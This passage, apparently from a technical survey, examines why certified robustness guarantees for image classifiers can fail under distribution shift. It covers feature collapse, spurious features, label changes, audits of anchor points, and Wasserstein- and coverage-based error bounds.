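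In the last row, both maps separate the training classes perfectly and put every new photograph exactly on an anchor. The anchors have the same margins and certified radius under either map, and coverage is 100%, so the two heads have identical guarantees. But the photograph at (1, −1) lands on a cat under x and on a dog under y, and one head is right about every new photograph while the other is wrong about every one. A single labelled new photograph would be enough to show which head is right.

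Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove general versions of all three cases. Source data are sufficient if every candidate that preserves the source also contracts and unifies. Otherwise, any learning method that succeeds on the problem fails on some almost identical problem. Its error there exceeds the lowest possible error by more than 25 percentage points, with probability at least one quarter, for arbitrarily large training sets. Unlabelled target data are sufficient if every candidate that preserves the source and contracts also unifies. Otherwise, any method fails under some relabelling of the target that changes no input or training label.

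When labelled target data are necessary, they suggest using them only to choose the map. For each candidate map, one classifies the labelled target points by their nearest source points and counts the errors. The number of labels required depends on how many different distance comparisons the candidates can make, and it grows only logarithmically with the size of the training set. These results assume that at least one candidate meets all three conditions, which one cannot confirm from the source data.

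A frozen encoder is the only candidate, so the conditions can be checked one by one. Labelled training data show whether the encoder preserves the source. Checking coverage is close to checking contraction, except that each anchor has its own radius. Unification is label agreement, which unlabelled measurements cannot establish.

### Different inputs with the same features

An encoder may map very different inputs to nearly the same features, which researchers call *feature collapse*. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example, in which a network was trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point far from both clusters ended up in the same place as one of them.

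Collapse does not reduce training accuracy, since one direction is enough to separate two classes. But the collapsed point lies so close to an anchor that even a very small radius around the anchor covers it. No distance or density computed from the features can mark the point as unusual. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) states that detecting unfamiliar inputs after such a collapse is impossible in principle.

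Some training objectives encourage networks to give different inputs similar features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied networks that feed their features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from its training examples. The objective for training the two together contains a penalty that shrinks as the training examples' features become more alike, so the network can lower its loss by pulling features together, even when the inputs are quite different.

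### Guaranteed regions that contain real changes

A guarantee can also be wrong because its region is too large. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies changes that alter an input's true label but not the prediction. One example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It is very stable because most small pixel changes do not cross the rounding threshold. However, an image that a person reads as a 4 and one that a person reads as a 1 can become identical after rounding.

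They also consider two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that must tell which sphere a point is on. The classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Its accuracy on random test points is almost 100%, since those 10 coordinates usually account for only a fiftieth of the squared length. But moving a typical point on the inner sphere by about 0.7 along the ignored coordinates puts it on the outer sphere without changing the classifier's score.

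A Lipschitz constant does not measure this weakness. The constant of a linear head is its largest singular value, which does not determine the smallest. The head responds only weakly to changes along directions with small singular values, and not at all to changes along directions that it maps to zero.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a network proven to give the correct test label for 87% of MNIST test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered 100 digits within this limit using an automatic method that moved each digit towards the most similar training image of another class. They then altered 50 more by hand and asked 40 people to label the results.

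| Altered digits | People agreed on a new label | Network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered automatically | 37% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | 88% | 12% |

The certificate was true throughout. The network gave the automatically altered digits their original test label 96% of the time, though people often judged that label to be no longer correct. On those digits whose class had changed for people, an undefended network matched the people's label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust networks. Networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often.

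For each image there is some smallest change that alters its true label. A radius larger than that includes changes that alter the label, while a smaller one leaves out many harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues show that two changes of the same Euclidean size can differ in whether they alter the label. A change of size 19 to an ImageNet photograph can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, or it can be barely visible random noise. Certified radii for photographs are still far smaller than 19 in pixel space, but a radius in feature space may include the pineapple image.

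Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a distance that solves this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label, so the nearest-neighbour rule would classify perfectly. A feature map can be seen as an attempt to approximate that distance, with errors of its own.

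They attribute the high certified accuracy to the dataset's lack of variety. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, so the number of bright pixels, which should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, predicts it fairly well. A network that relies on such a feature can be both accurate and extremely stable on the test set. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network did.

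Sometimes the anchor is ambiguous. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined inputs that the verifier α,β-CROWN had reported as errors because a tiny change altered the prediction. Checking by hand, they found the new prediction defensible for 79 of 695 reported errors on an MNIST network and 35 of 615 on a CIFAR-10 network. In one case, the original digit was a 0 that also looked like a 6, and the new prediction was 6. Such an input makes a poor anchor because test points near it could fairly have either label.

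They also tried replacing the human judge with nine other classifiers, accepting any label that at least three of them gave. On the MNIST network, this rule accepted only 35 of the 79 defensible predictions. Other models are therefore a weak substitute for people in judging whether two images share a label.

### Features that predict the label only in training

An encoder can keep the classes far apart by relying on something that happens to accompany the label. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, study a training objective that spreads out the features of the whole dataset while keeping each class compact. This tends to put the classes in perpendicular directions, which favours large margins.

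They trained an encoder with it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the training waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. They then tested the encoder on birds with the opposite background. Accuracy was 57.1% for landbirds on water and 10.9% for waterbirds on land, where guessing would give 50%.

Their theoretical example isolates the cause. Half the birds are waterbirds, and the background, land or water, matches the bird in 99% of the training photographs. The encoder's output depends only on the background, with land mapped to (1, 0) and water to (0, 1), and the head uses these two coordinates as its scores. Every anchor therefore has a margin of 1 and a certified radius of 0.71, which is the largest possible because it is half the distance between the two feature vectors.

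Now suppose the match falls from 99% to 1% in the new data. Every new photograph still lands exactly on an anchor, so coverage is 100%, but 99% of the predictions are wrong. The training objective has the same value on the new data as on the old. Zhou and colleagues prove that such an encoder can come arbitrarily close to both the best possible value of the objective and 100% error on new data, even though a perfectly reliable feature is available. Requiring the same linear transformation of the features to be optimal in several training environments doesn't exclude this kind of encoder.

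If the background ever mismatches the bird in training, an encoder that uses the bird scores slightly higher than one that uses the background, so the proof is about nearly optimal encoders. The proof also doesn't show that training would find the encoder that uses the background, although the Waterbirds experiment suggests that training can.

Unlabelled data cannot reveal the problem in this example, because half of the feature vectors are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1) both before and after the shift. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove that a rule which fits enough training data also works on new data if both datasets have the same joint distribution over the features that the learned rule and the true rule use, even if the datasets differ in other ways. The bird example does not meet this condition. The learned rule uses the background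 and the true rule uses the bird, and although each has the same distribution as before, their combinations have changed. One can inspect which features a head uses, but to check the condition one would also need to know which features determine the true label.

### New classes and changed labels

If a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a photograph of a fox, no anchor has the right label, so every fox that an anchor covers is misclassified. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) prove that if nothing is known about the labels of inputs outside the training domain, the safest prediction in the worst case gives every class the same probability. For a classifier that may abstain, the equivalent is to abstain.

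New classes can overlap with old ones. Liu and colleagues mention that CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 contains trucks. Whether "truck" is a wrong answer for a pickup depends on the labelling rule, which someone has to settle before counting errors.

The labelling rule can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose an eye clinic decides to refer patients at an earlier stage of a disease. A retinal photograph identical to an anchor labelled "do not refer" may now have the true label "refer". The distance between the two is zero in both pixels and features, so no feature map or separation between classes can help detect the change.

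Aaronson and colleagues connect this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. Aaronson and colleagues prefer "green" because it depends on the kind of stone and not on the date. This is a sensible default, but if the clinic's rule has changed, the date is relevant and only new labels will reveal the change.

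### Keeping distances in both directions

A *bi-Lipschitz* feature map has a lower limit on distances as well as an upper one. For some positive constants ℓ and L, every pair of inputs satisfies

ℓ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖phi(x) − phi(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The upper limit is the Lipschitz condition. The lower limit prevents feature collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have features that are some distance apart.

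Liu and colleagues use this idea in Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), a method that makes two changes to an ordinary network. It limits the spectral norms of the layers inside residual blocks, and it replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. If the branch g of a residual block has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, the block can lengthen distances by at most a factor of 1 + α, by the rule for sums, and can shorten them by at most a factor of 1 − α. After N blocks, the limits are

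ℓ = (1 − α)^N and L = (1 + α)^N

With ten blocks and α = 0.1, the lower and upper limits are 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, they are 0.001 and 58, so the lower limit permits near collapse.

van Amersfoort and colleagues tested how well networks with a Gaussian process on top could tell CIFAR-10 images, which were familiar, from SVHN house numbers, which were not. The table uses the same ranking measure as the earlier comparison of SPADE with simpler methods.

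| Method | Without distance limits | With distance limits |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 49.8% | 95.9% |
| GPDNN | 87.6% | 95.8% |

Without the limits, SV-DKL did no better than guessing, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.6%. The networks with limits also had a different architecture, a wide residual network instead of a VGG-19, which may explain part of the difference.

The limits in SNGP are not sound bounds. The formula for ℓ requires features with as many dimensions as the input, but most classifiers reduce the number of dimensions, so no positive lower limit can hold for all inputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only for approximate preservation. They add that a very strict limit on g would push each block towards leaving its input unchanged. van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers, which SNGP leaves unconstrained, had Lipschitz constants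 of up to about 12. They extended the limit to these layers, but for most convolutions they estimated the norm with a method that approaches it from below. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* describes networks whose two constants are set by construction.

Researchers have disagreed about how well such methods work. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) concluded that no earlier method based on feature distances or densities matched deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says that SNGP does match them, with close to the computation of a single network. A known weakness of SNGP is that its uncertainty depends on the amount of training data. In a test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, a model trained on 1,000 points was very uncertain in a region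 without data. With a million points from the same distribution, it was as certain there as near the data.

A lower Lipschitz limit ℓ ensures that a test point covered by the guarantee is close to its anchor in pixels as well as in features. If the certified radius in feature space is 1.57 and ℓ is 0.1, every covered photograph is within 15.7 of its anchor in pixel space. This excludes many unrelated images, but also useful cases. Two photographs of one cat in different light may be 20 apart in pixels. Their features must then be at least 2 apart, so neither can cover the other.

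With the lower limit, the method sometimes gives no answer where it would otherwise give a false assurance. In the last row of the earlier table, the map keeps both coordinates, so it preserves all distances exactly. The training cat at (1, 1) and the training dog at (−1, −1) have certified radii of at most 1.41. The new photographs are 2 units from both, so no anchor covers them.

But this worked only because the animal and the background were equally prominent. Suppose the background coordinate is ten times as large, with the training cat at (10, 1) and the training dog at (−10, −1). A head that puts its boundary halfway between them gives each a radius of about 10. A cat on the dog's background, at (−10, 1), is only 2 units from the training dog, so the head is guaranteed to call it a dog. Preserving distances doesn't help when the difference that matters is small in the input, or when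 labels change. It helps detect a new class only if its members look different enough from the training examples.

### Auditing pairs of anchors and test points

Label agreement may fail on the new data without any detectable change in the features, so the direct test is to have qualified people label a random sample of covered test points and compare each label with that of its anchor. The share that disagree is an estimate of the classifier's error rate on covered points.

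Annotators labelling the test points should not see the anchor or the prediction, because seeing a label may influence their judgement. They should be able to give an ambiguous input more than one label, or say that no class fits. The sample of pairs has to be random, since choosing doubtful-looking pairs would overstate the problem and choosing close pairs would probably understate it.

If 300 random pairs contain no disagreement, the true disagreement rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If 6 of the 300 disagree, the estimate is 2% and the upper limit is just under 4%. A single rate may hide a group that does much worse. The Waterbirds test contained 2,255 landbirds on water and 642 waterbirds on land, and the combined accuracy was 46.8%, but accuracy on the waterbirds was only 10.9%. A sample of 300 would contain about three members of a group that makes up 1% of the data, so important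 groups need their own samples.

The audit can also improve the guarantee. If disagreement rises with the distance between the test point and its anchor, one can stop relying on anchors beyond some distance. One can also drop an anchor that disagrees with many of its test points. The error rate after these changes has to be estimated on a fresh sample, because the first sample was used to choose them. The audit also has to be repeated whenever the data or the labelling rule may have changed again.

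*CANDOR* describes a related measurement for comparing encoders before anyone trains a head. For each medical image that shows a disease (a positive), it finds the five most similar positives and the five most similar negatives in feature space. The image is *discordant* if the negatives are, on average, more similar to it than the positives are. The discordance rate is the share of positives that are discordant.

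The two sets that supply the neighbours must be the same size. If the features contain no information about the disease, swapping the labels of two equal sets changes nothing, so half of the positives are discordant on average. If the sets are unequal, the larger one contains closer neighbours by chance alone. On chest X-rays, where most images are negative for any given disease, all 11 encoders seemed worse than chance with unequal sets, with 73% to 93% of positives discordant. The rates were 28% to 46% with equal sets.

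The next table gives the lowest discordance rate that any encoder reached on each task, and the rate for a randomly initialised network. For birds and aircraft, a positive is a member of one species or aircraft model, and the negatives come from closely related species or models.

| Task | Best encoder | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| Aircraft models | 3.5% | 44.1% |
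| Bird species | 4.5% | 43.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 9.9% | 24.4% |
| Skin cancer | 18.7% | 37.3% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 27.7% | 46.3% |
| Glaucoma | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Mammography findings | 46.4% | 53.6% |

An anchor's label seems likely to match that of a nearby tissue sample, but for a nearby mammogram the match rate is barely better than chance. Features can still be useful when this rate is near 50%. Linear heads on trained encoders detected glaucoma better than chance, because a head can give more weight to the informative directions, while plain distance weights all directions equally.

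Discordance is related to actual errors. On chest X-rays, trained heads missed 30.1% of discordant positives and 16.5% of other positives. But identifying a discordant image requires its true label. *CANDOR* also tested a score that doesn't need the image's label, based on how mixed the labels of its nearest training neighbours are. This score ranked a random error of the head above a random correct answer only 52% of the time, compared with 87% for the head's own confidence.

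The measurements compare images from the same hospital, or at least the same dataset, so they do not test agreement across a shift. An auditor could adapt the method by taking labelled positives from the new hospital and looking for their neighbours among the anchors. The chance level would still be one half, because the swapping argument applies only to the sets that supply the neighbours. A rate well above the original hospital's would suggest that the anchors' labels no longer apply to the new hospital's images.

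## Bounding accuracy on the shifted data

An audit of covered points gives the classifier's error rate on those points, but deciding whether to use the classifier on new data requires a bound on its error over the whole new distribution, including the points that no anchor covers. Such a bound can come from counting the points for which the guarantee is missing or misleading, or from bounding how far the distribution as a whole has moved. As before, the source is the distribution that produced the training data and the target is the new one.

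### Counting uncovered points and disagreements

If the classifier gets a target point wrong, then either no anchor covers the point or an anchor covers it and has a different label. Therefore

target error ≤ share of points that no anchor covers + share of points that an anchor covers but whose label differs from the anchor's

In the earlier example, anchors covered 800 of 1,000 test photographs, and 40 of those 800 showed a different animal from their anchor. The error is therefore at least 4% and at most 4% + 20% = 24%, depending on how many of the 200 uncovered photographs the classifier gets wrong.

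Estimating coverage takes no labels. Suppose anchors cover 80% of a random sample of 10,000 target points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the observed share minus

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where n is the sample size. For δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000 this is 0.012, so the coverage of the whole target distribution is at least 78.8% with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation gives 79.3%.

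The calculation assumes independent draws from the target distribution. Ten thousand frames from one video contain much less information than 10,000 separate photographs. The feature map, head and anchors must also be fixed before the sample is examined. Trying 20 feature maps on the same 10,000 points and keeping the one with the highest coverage requires dividing δ by 20, which lowers the limit to 78.3%.

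Estimating the second share requires labels. In the earlier audit, 6 of 300 random covered pairs disagreed, so the disagreement rate is below 4% with 95% confidence. This limit and the limit on the first share hold together with at least 90% confidence, so the target error is at most 1 − 0.788 × 0.96, or about 24%.

Those 300 labels could instead have gone to random target photographs, covered or not. If the classifier got 15 of them wrong, its error would be below 8% with 95% confidence. Measuring the error directly gives a much tighter bound here, because the coverage bound counts every uncovered point as a mistake. The coverage bound is more useful for a classifier that abstains on uncovered points, since its error on the points it answers is the disagreement rate. Recomputing coverage on each new batch also requires no labels, and a fall from 80% to 60% is a warning. But stable coverage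 does not prove stable accuracy, because the disagreement rate may have risen.

### Pairing source and target points

The second method uses the Wasserstein distance. It pairs every source point with a target point that has the same label, so that the average distance W between partners is as small as possible. If the classifier gets a target point wrong, the margin of the true label there is zero or negative. For any γ > 0, the margin of the same label at the source partner is either below γ or at least γ. In the second case, the margin falls by at least γ over the distance d between the two points, which requires √2 × L × d ≥ γ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores.

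The average distance is W, so at most a share W/t of the pairs can be a distance t or more apart. (This is Markov's inequality.) Setting t to γ/(√2 × L) gives

target error ≤ source share with margin below γ + √2 × L × W / γ

Suppose 25% of source points have a margin below 1, and L is 1. If W is 0.1, the target error is at most 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.39. If W is 0.5, the bound is 0.96, which is almost no guarantee.

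A point with margin γ has a certified radius of γ/(√2 × L). The first term is therefore the share of source points without a certified radius of at least r, and the second is W/r. Published certified robust accuracies can thus be converted into limits on target error. The next table does this for the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, under three hypothetical shifts in pixel space. The network's error on unaltered test images is 15%.

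| Radius r | Source images certified | Limit on target error, W = 0.01 | W = 0.05 | W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 73.2% | 33.9% | 62.2% | 97.6% |
| 0.28 | 58.8% | 44.7% | 58.9% | 76.6% |
| 0.42 | 43.3% | 59.1% | 68.5% | 80.3% |

All three rows are valid limits, so one can use the smallest in each column. The best radius grows with the shift.

The bound is loose for many shifts because W is an average. If every photograph moves by exactly 0.1, no photograph with a certified radius above 0.1 can change class. But an average of 0.1 also allows 14% of the photographs to move by 0.71 while the rest stay still, and the bound has to cover this case. Limiting the average of a higher power of the distance excludes some of these uneven shifts. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses the same reasoning for p-th powers to prove that at most a share (W/r)^p of the mass can travel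 a distance r. If the root mean square distance is 0.1, the limit in the first example falls from 0.39 to 0.27.

Pairing points of equal label is possible only if the classes are equally common in both distributions. If half of the source photographs and 60% of the target photographs show cats, at least 10% of the pairs must have different labels. The simplest remedy is to count every such pair as an error:

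target error ≤ source share with margin below γ + √2 × L × W / γ + share of pairs with different labels

This bound holds for any pairing, with W as the average distance between paired points. A pair with mismatched labels adds one point's worth of error, which is less than a same-label pair more than r apart adds, so the mismatched pair is the better choice.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

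Gokavarapu and colleagues bound the rise in average loss under covariate shift by the product of W and the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network, with no term for labels. The earlier example of a classifier that calls every photograph a cat contradicts this bound, and a numerical version shows how large the error can be.

Let the source inputs be uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 and the target inputs between 0.2 and 0.3. In both distributions the true label is 0 below 0.15 and 1 above it, so this is a covariate shift. The classifier outputs 0 everywhere, and the loss is the absolute difference between its output and the label. The source loss is 0, the Wasserstein distance W is 0.2, and the network's Lipschitz constant is 0, so the lemma bounds the target loss by 0, but the actual target loss is 1. Making both regions narrower and moving them closer to 0.15 makes W arbitrarily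 small without changing either loss.

The proof compares the losses at two inputs using the first input's labels for both. For the inputs 0.05 and 0.25, it uses label 0 twice, so the comparison shows no difference, although the loss is 0 at the first input and 1 at the second. The general step from distances to averages is correct, and *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves it for any Lipschitz function of a data point. But the average loss at an input depends on the labels as well as the network, so a Lipschitz constant for the network does not make that loss Lipschitz.

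Gokavarapu and colleagues give a similar example, in which every label is 0 in the source and 1 in the target while the inputs barely move. They point out that it violates covariate shift, because the same input has two different labels. Putting the source and target inputs in separate regions removes that objection. Their worked example with a linear classifier is correct, but only because it gives each target point the label of its source partner, which amounts to assuming label agreement.

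*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step in its method for predicting how much a model's error on its original data will change after retraining on shifted data. The proof assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the input for each fixed label, then treats the average loss as Lipschitz even though the label may change. The method also estimates the Lipschitz constant as a high percentile of sampled gradient lengths, such as the 99th, which is not a sound bound. Its score may still be useful for ranking. Among 20 candidate models for classifying sketches, the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true increase in error. The network's ordinary confidence did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.87 in absolute value, and it separated harmful updates from harmless ones almost perfectly.

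Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a correct version. They pair source and target inputs by optimal transport, the method of finding the cheapest pairing, with a small added penalty that makes the best pairing unique. They then measure how much the label distributions of the two partners differ. For a classifier with Lipschitz constant L_h and a loss that changes by at most L_out per unit of output and L_lab per unit of label, the bound is

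target loss ≤ source loss + L_h × L_out × (input distance) + L_lab × (average label difference between partners)

In the example above, the classifier's constant is 0 and the average label difference is 1, so the bound gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which equals the true loss.

The zero-one loss is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. One can replace it with a ramp that is 1 for margins of zero or less and falls linearly to 0 at γ. The ramp is 1/γ-Lipschitz in the margin and never below the zero-one loss, so it gives the margin bound with the ramp's average over the source data in place of the share of source points with margins below γ. If the 25% of source points with margins below 1 have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 0.125. The upper bound on the error for W = 0.5 then falls from 0.96 to 0.83.

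Estimating the label term requires labelled target data, and anyone who has that data can measure the error directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a loss of accuracy than for predicting it. Chen and Xia applied it to a competition on predicting enzyme stability, with 60 enzyme families as the source and each of 120 others as a separate target. For most targets the bound was only slightly above the measured error, and they concluded that differences in labels, rather than in inputs, had caused the poor results.

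Bounding the label term requires an assumption when the target data are unlabelled. If source and target points of different classes are always at least s apart, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction W/s of pairs have different labels. For s = 2 and W = 0.1, this adds 5 percentage points to the limit. As with r-separation, training data alone cannot confirm the value of s.

### Two older ways to state the problem

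Research on domain adaptation, which is the problem of using a model on data from a new source, met the same obstacle much earlier. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound in 2010 that has three terms:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + joint error

The divergence measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers from a chosen set can change between the source and the target. The joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in the set can reach. Neither quantity requires a Lipschitz constant.

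In the example with the constant classifier, one of the last two terms has to be large. If the set contains only constant classifiers, the divergence is 0 but the joint error is 1, since any constant answer is wrong on one of the two regions. If the set also contains threshold classifiers, the one with threshold 0.15 makes the joint error 0. But two threshold classifiers can disagree on the whole target while agreeing on the whole source, so the divergence reaches its maximum and the bound is again 1. Unlabelled data can help estimate the divergence but not the joint error.

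In 2019, Han Zhao and colleagues replaced the joint error with the average difference between the source's labelling rule and the target's. Chen and Xia object that this difference is not well defined where only one of the distributions has data. For example, source photographs can't determine what label the source's rule would give to a kind of image that occurs only in the target. Chen and Xia's label term avoids the problem by pairing source points with target points and comparing the source label of one with the target label of the other.

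*Distributionally robust optimisation* starts from a chosen distance ρ and asks for the worst average loss over all distributions within that distance of the source. For the Wasserstein distance, there is a formula that replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number λ. Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi based a certificate on it in 2018. The worst average loss is the minimum, over all λ ≥ 0, of

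λ × ρ + the source average of max over z of (loss(z) − λ × c(z, z₀))

Here z₀ is a source point, c(z, z₀) is the cost of moving it to z, and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose the cost is the distance and the loss grows by at most L per unit of distance. If λ = L, moving a point raises its loss by no more than the penalty, so the maximum is the loss at z₀. The worst average loss is then at most the source loss plus L × ρ, which is the Lipschitz bound.

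The labels are part of z, so the cost function must assign a cost to changing them. If this cost is infinite, labels cannot change, and only pairs with the same label need to be considered, as before. If it is finite, the worst-case distribution may also change labels, so L must be large enough to cover the resulting jump in the loss.

The certificate by Sinha and colleagues requires a known bound on how quickly the gradient of the loss changes. The 2021 bound by Zac Cranko and colleagues uses the model's Lipschitz constant. Both become loose for large networks. Kan and colleagues combine their stability result for transformers with distributionally robust optimisation to limit the loss on shifted data, but that limit holds only for an ideally trained model.

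### Estimating how far the distribution has moved

The table of limits for CIFAR-10 assumes that W is known. To compute the *plug-in estimate* of W, researchers draw a sample from each distribution, pair the points across the two samples so that the average distance is as small as possible, and use that average. In high dimensions this estimate is far too large, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. In a standard normal distribution with 100 dimensions, two random points are typically about 14 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 other points is still about 11 away. With samples of 10,000 points, the plug-in estimate would therefore be above 10 even if the two distributions were identical.

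More data helps very little in high dimensions. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) explains that the Wasserstein distance between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Halving it takes about 1,000 times as many points in 10 dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as many in 100. No other way of estimating the distribution does better in the worst case. *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* (2019) proves that estimating only the distance between two distributions is not significantly easier than estimating the distributions themselves.

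Coverage, by contrast, is a share of points, so 10,000 points are enough to estimate it to within about 1.2 percentage points in any number of dimensions.

*Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) notes that, for squared distances, the plug-in estimate is on average an upper bound, so its error is at least in the safe direction. But the excess does not shrink along with the true distance, so a tiny shift still gives a large estimate and a useless limit on the classifier's error.

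To remove the excess, Chen and Xia split each sample in half and compute the plug-in distance between source and target halves, and also between the two halves of the same sample. The second distance comes only from sampling. They subtract its square from the square of the first and take the square root. If source and target halves are 14 apart and halves of the same sample are 13.9 apart, the estimate is √(14² − 13.9²) ≈ 1.7. In their tests with normal distributions in 70 dimensions, the estimate stayed close to the true distance.

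But a certificate needs an upper limit on W, and the corrected estimate can be too low. It is also sensitive to small errors because it is the difference of two large numbers. If the distance between halves were 13.8 instead of 13.9, the result would be 2.4 instead of 1.7. Chen and Xia prove that the estimate approaches the true distance as the samples grow, but their theorem doesn't give a required sample size. Anjidani and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to a plug-in distance. They describe this margin as vanishing, but it equals an unknown constant times (ln(4/δ)/n)^(1/d). With 10,000 images, 2,048 features and δ = 0.05, the second factor is 0.996, so the margin is still almost as large as the constant.

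Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, show that the difficulty largely disappears if the two distributions differ only along a few directions, because the number of those directions then matters instead of d. They also conjecture that any estimator that can be computed efficiently would still suffer from the high dimension.

Unlabelled data can only give the smallest average distance over all pairings of source and target inputs, but the margin bound needs pairs with equal labels, which may be much farther apart. Suppose the source has cats at 0 and dogs at 10, and the target has them swapped. The inputs have the same distribution in both, so the unlabelled distance is 0, but pairs with equal labels are 10 apart.

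### Measuring the shift in feature space

The margin bound also holds when distances are measured between feature vectors. L is then the Lipschitz constant of the head alone, so the bound applies even if the frozen encoder has no usable Lipschitz constant. For a linear head, the largest distance between any two weight vectors can replace √2 × L.

Moving to feature space does not always reduce the dimension, and when it does, the reduction can be modest. Chen and Xia used 2,048 features from a ResNet-50, compared with the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. But the decisions of a ten-class linear head depend only on the features' components along the differences between its weight vectors, which span at most nine dimensions. Projecting the features onto that span before measuring W preserves the decisions and the Lipschitz constant and increases no distance, so W can be estimated in at most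 nine dimensions instead of thousands.

W may be small in feature space even when the labels disagree widely. In the earlier bird example, the features depend only on the background, which matches the bird in 99% of source photographs and 1% of target photographs. The features have the same distribution in both, so W is 0, but at least 98% of the pairs have different labels. The source error is 1%, and all correct predictions have a margin of 1. The repaired bound is therefore 1% + 0 + 98% = 99%, which equals the true target error, whereas the bound without the label term would be 1%.

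A feature-space distance also doesn't translate directly into a pixel-space one. Anjidani and colleagues assume a bi-Lipschitz feature map, so each distance bounds the other, but they set the conversion factor to 1 by default instead of deriving it. The source features should come from held-out images, because training may cluster the features of training images more tightly than those of new images from the same source.

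In feature-space experiments, Chen and Xia used labelled target data to estimate the bound. The estimate followed the test error closely on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours shift between training and test data. It was looser on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, but still rose and fell with the error.

### Adding noise instead of bounding the network

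Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the network's Lipschitz constant by adding random noise to its input, as in randomized smoothing. They define the distance between two labelled images as infinite if the labels differ, which builds label agreement into W. If each input gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the accuracy on the target is lower than on the source by at most

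erf(W / (2√2 × σ))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. For W = σ/2 the loss is at most 19.7 percentage points, and for W = σ it is at most 38.3.

The proof starts with two images that have the same label and are a distance d apart. Adding noise turns each image into a distribution of possible inputs. A classifier's accuracies on the two distributions can differ by at most the part that does not overlap, which is erf(d/(2√2 × σ)). This function is concave for d ≥ 0, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance, which gives the bound. The noise gives the accuracy a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ for any network.

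Unlike ordinary randomized smoothing, this method needs only one noisy copy of each image, because it certifies average accuracy rather than individual predictions. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds, and the certificate held with 99.9% confidence.

The distance does not have to be Euclidean. Kumar and colleagues also measure how much one must scale the red, green and blue channels to turn one image into another. For this distance, instead of adding noise, they pick one colour channel at random and rescale it so that its brightest pixel is 1. Scaling the channels beforehand then does not change what the network receives, so its accuracy does not depend on the distance. On CIFAR-10, this method guaranteed 87.1% accuracy under colour shifts of any size. A similar method, which rotates the hue by a random angle, guaranteed 87.9% under any hue shift.

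These guarantees are strong but apply only to narrow shifts. Every target image must be an exact colour-shifted copy of an image the source could produce, with the same label. If a new camera also blurs the picture slightly, the distance is infinite and the certificate no longer applies. The method also requires that applying two transformations in a row be the same as applying one with their parameters added, which is true of colour scaling but not of most real changes.

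Kumar and colleagues also certify accuracy against attackers who can spread a limited average change unevenly over the images, for example by leaving the hardest ones unchanged. Such uneven changes make the margin bound loose. For the Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was far above an undefended network's accuracy under such an attack.

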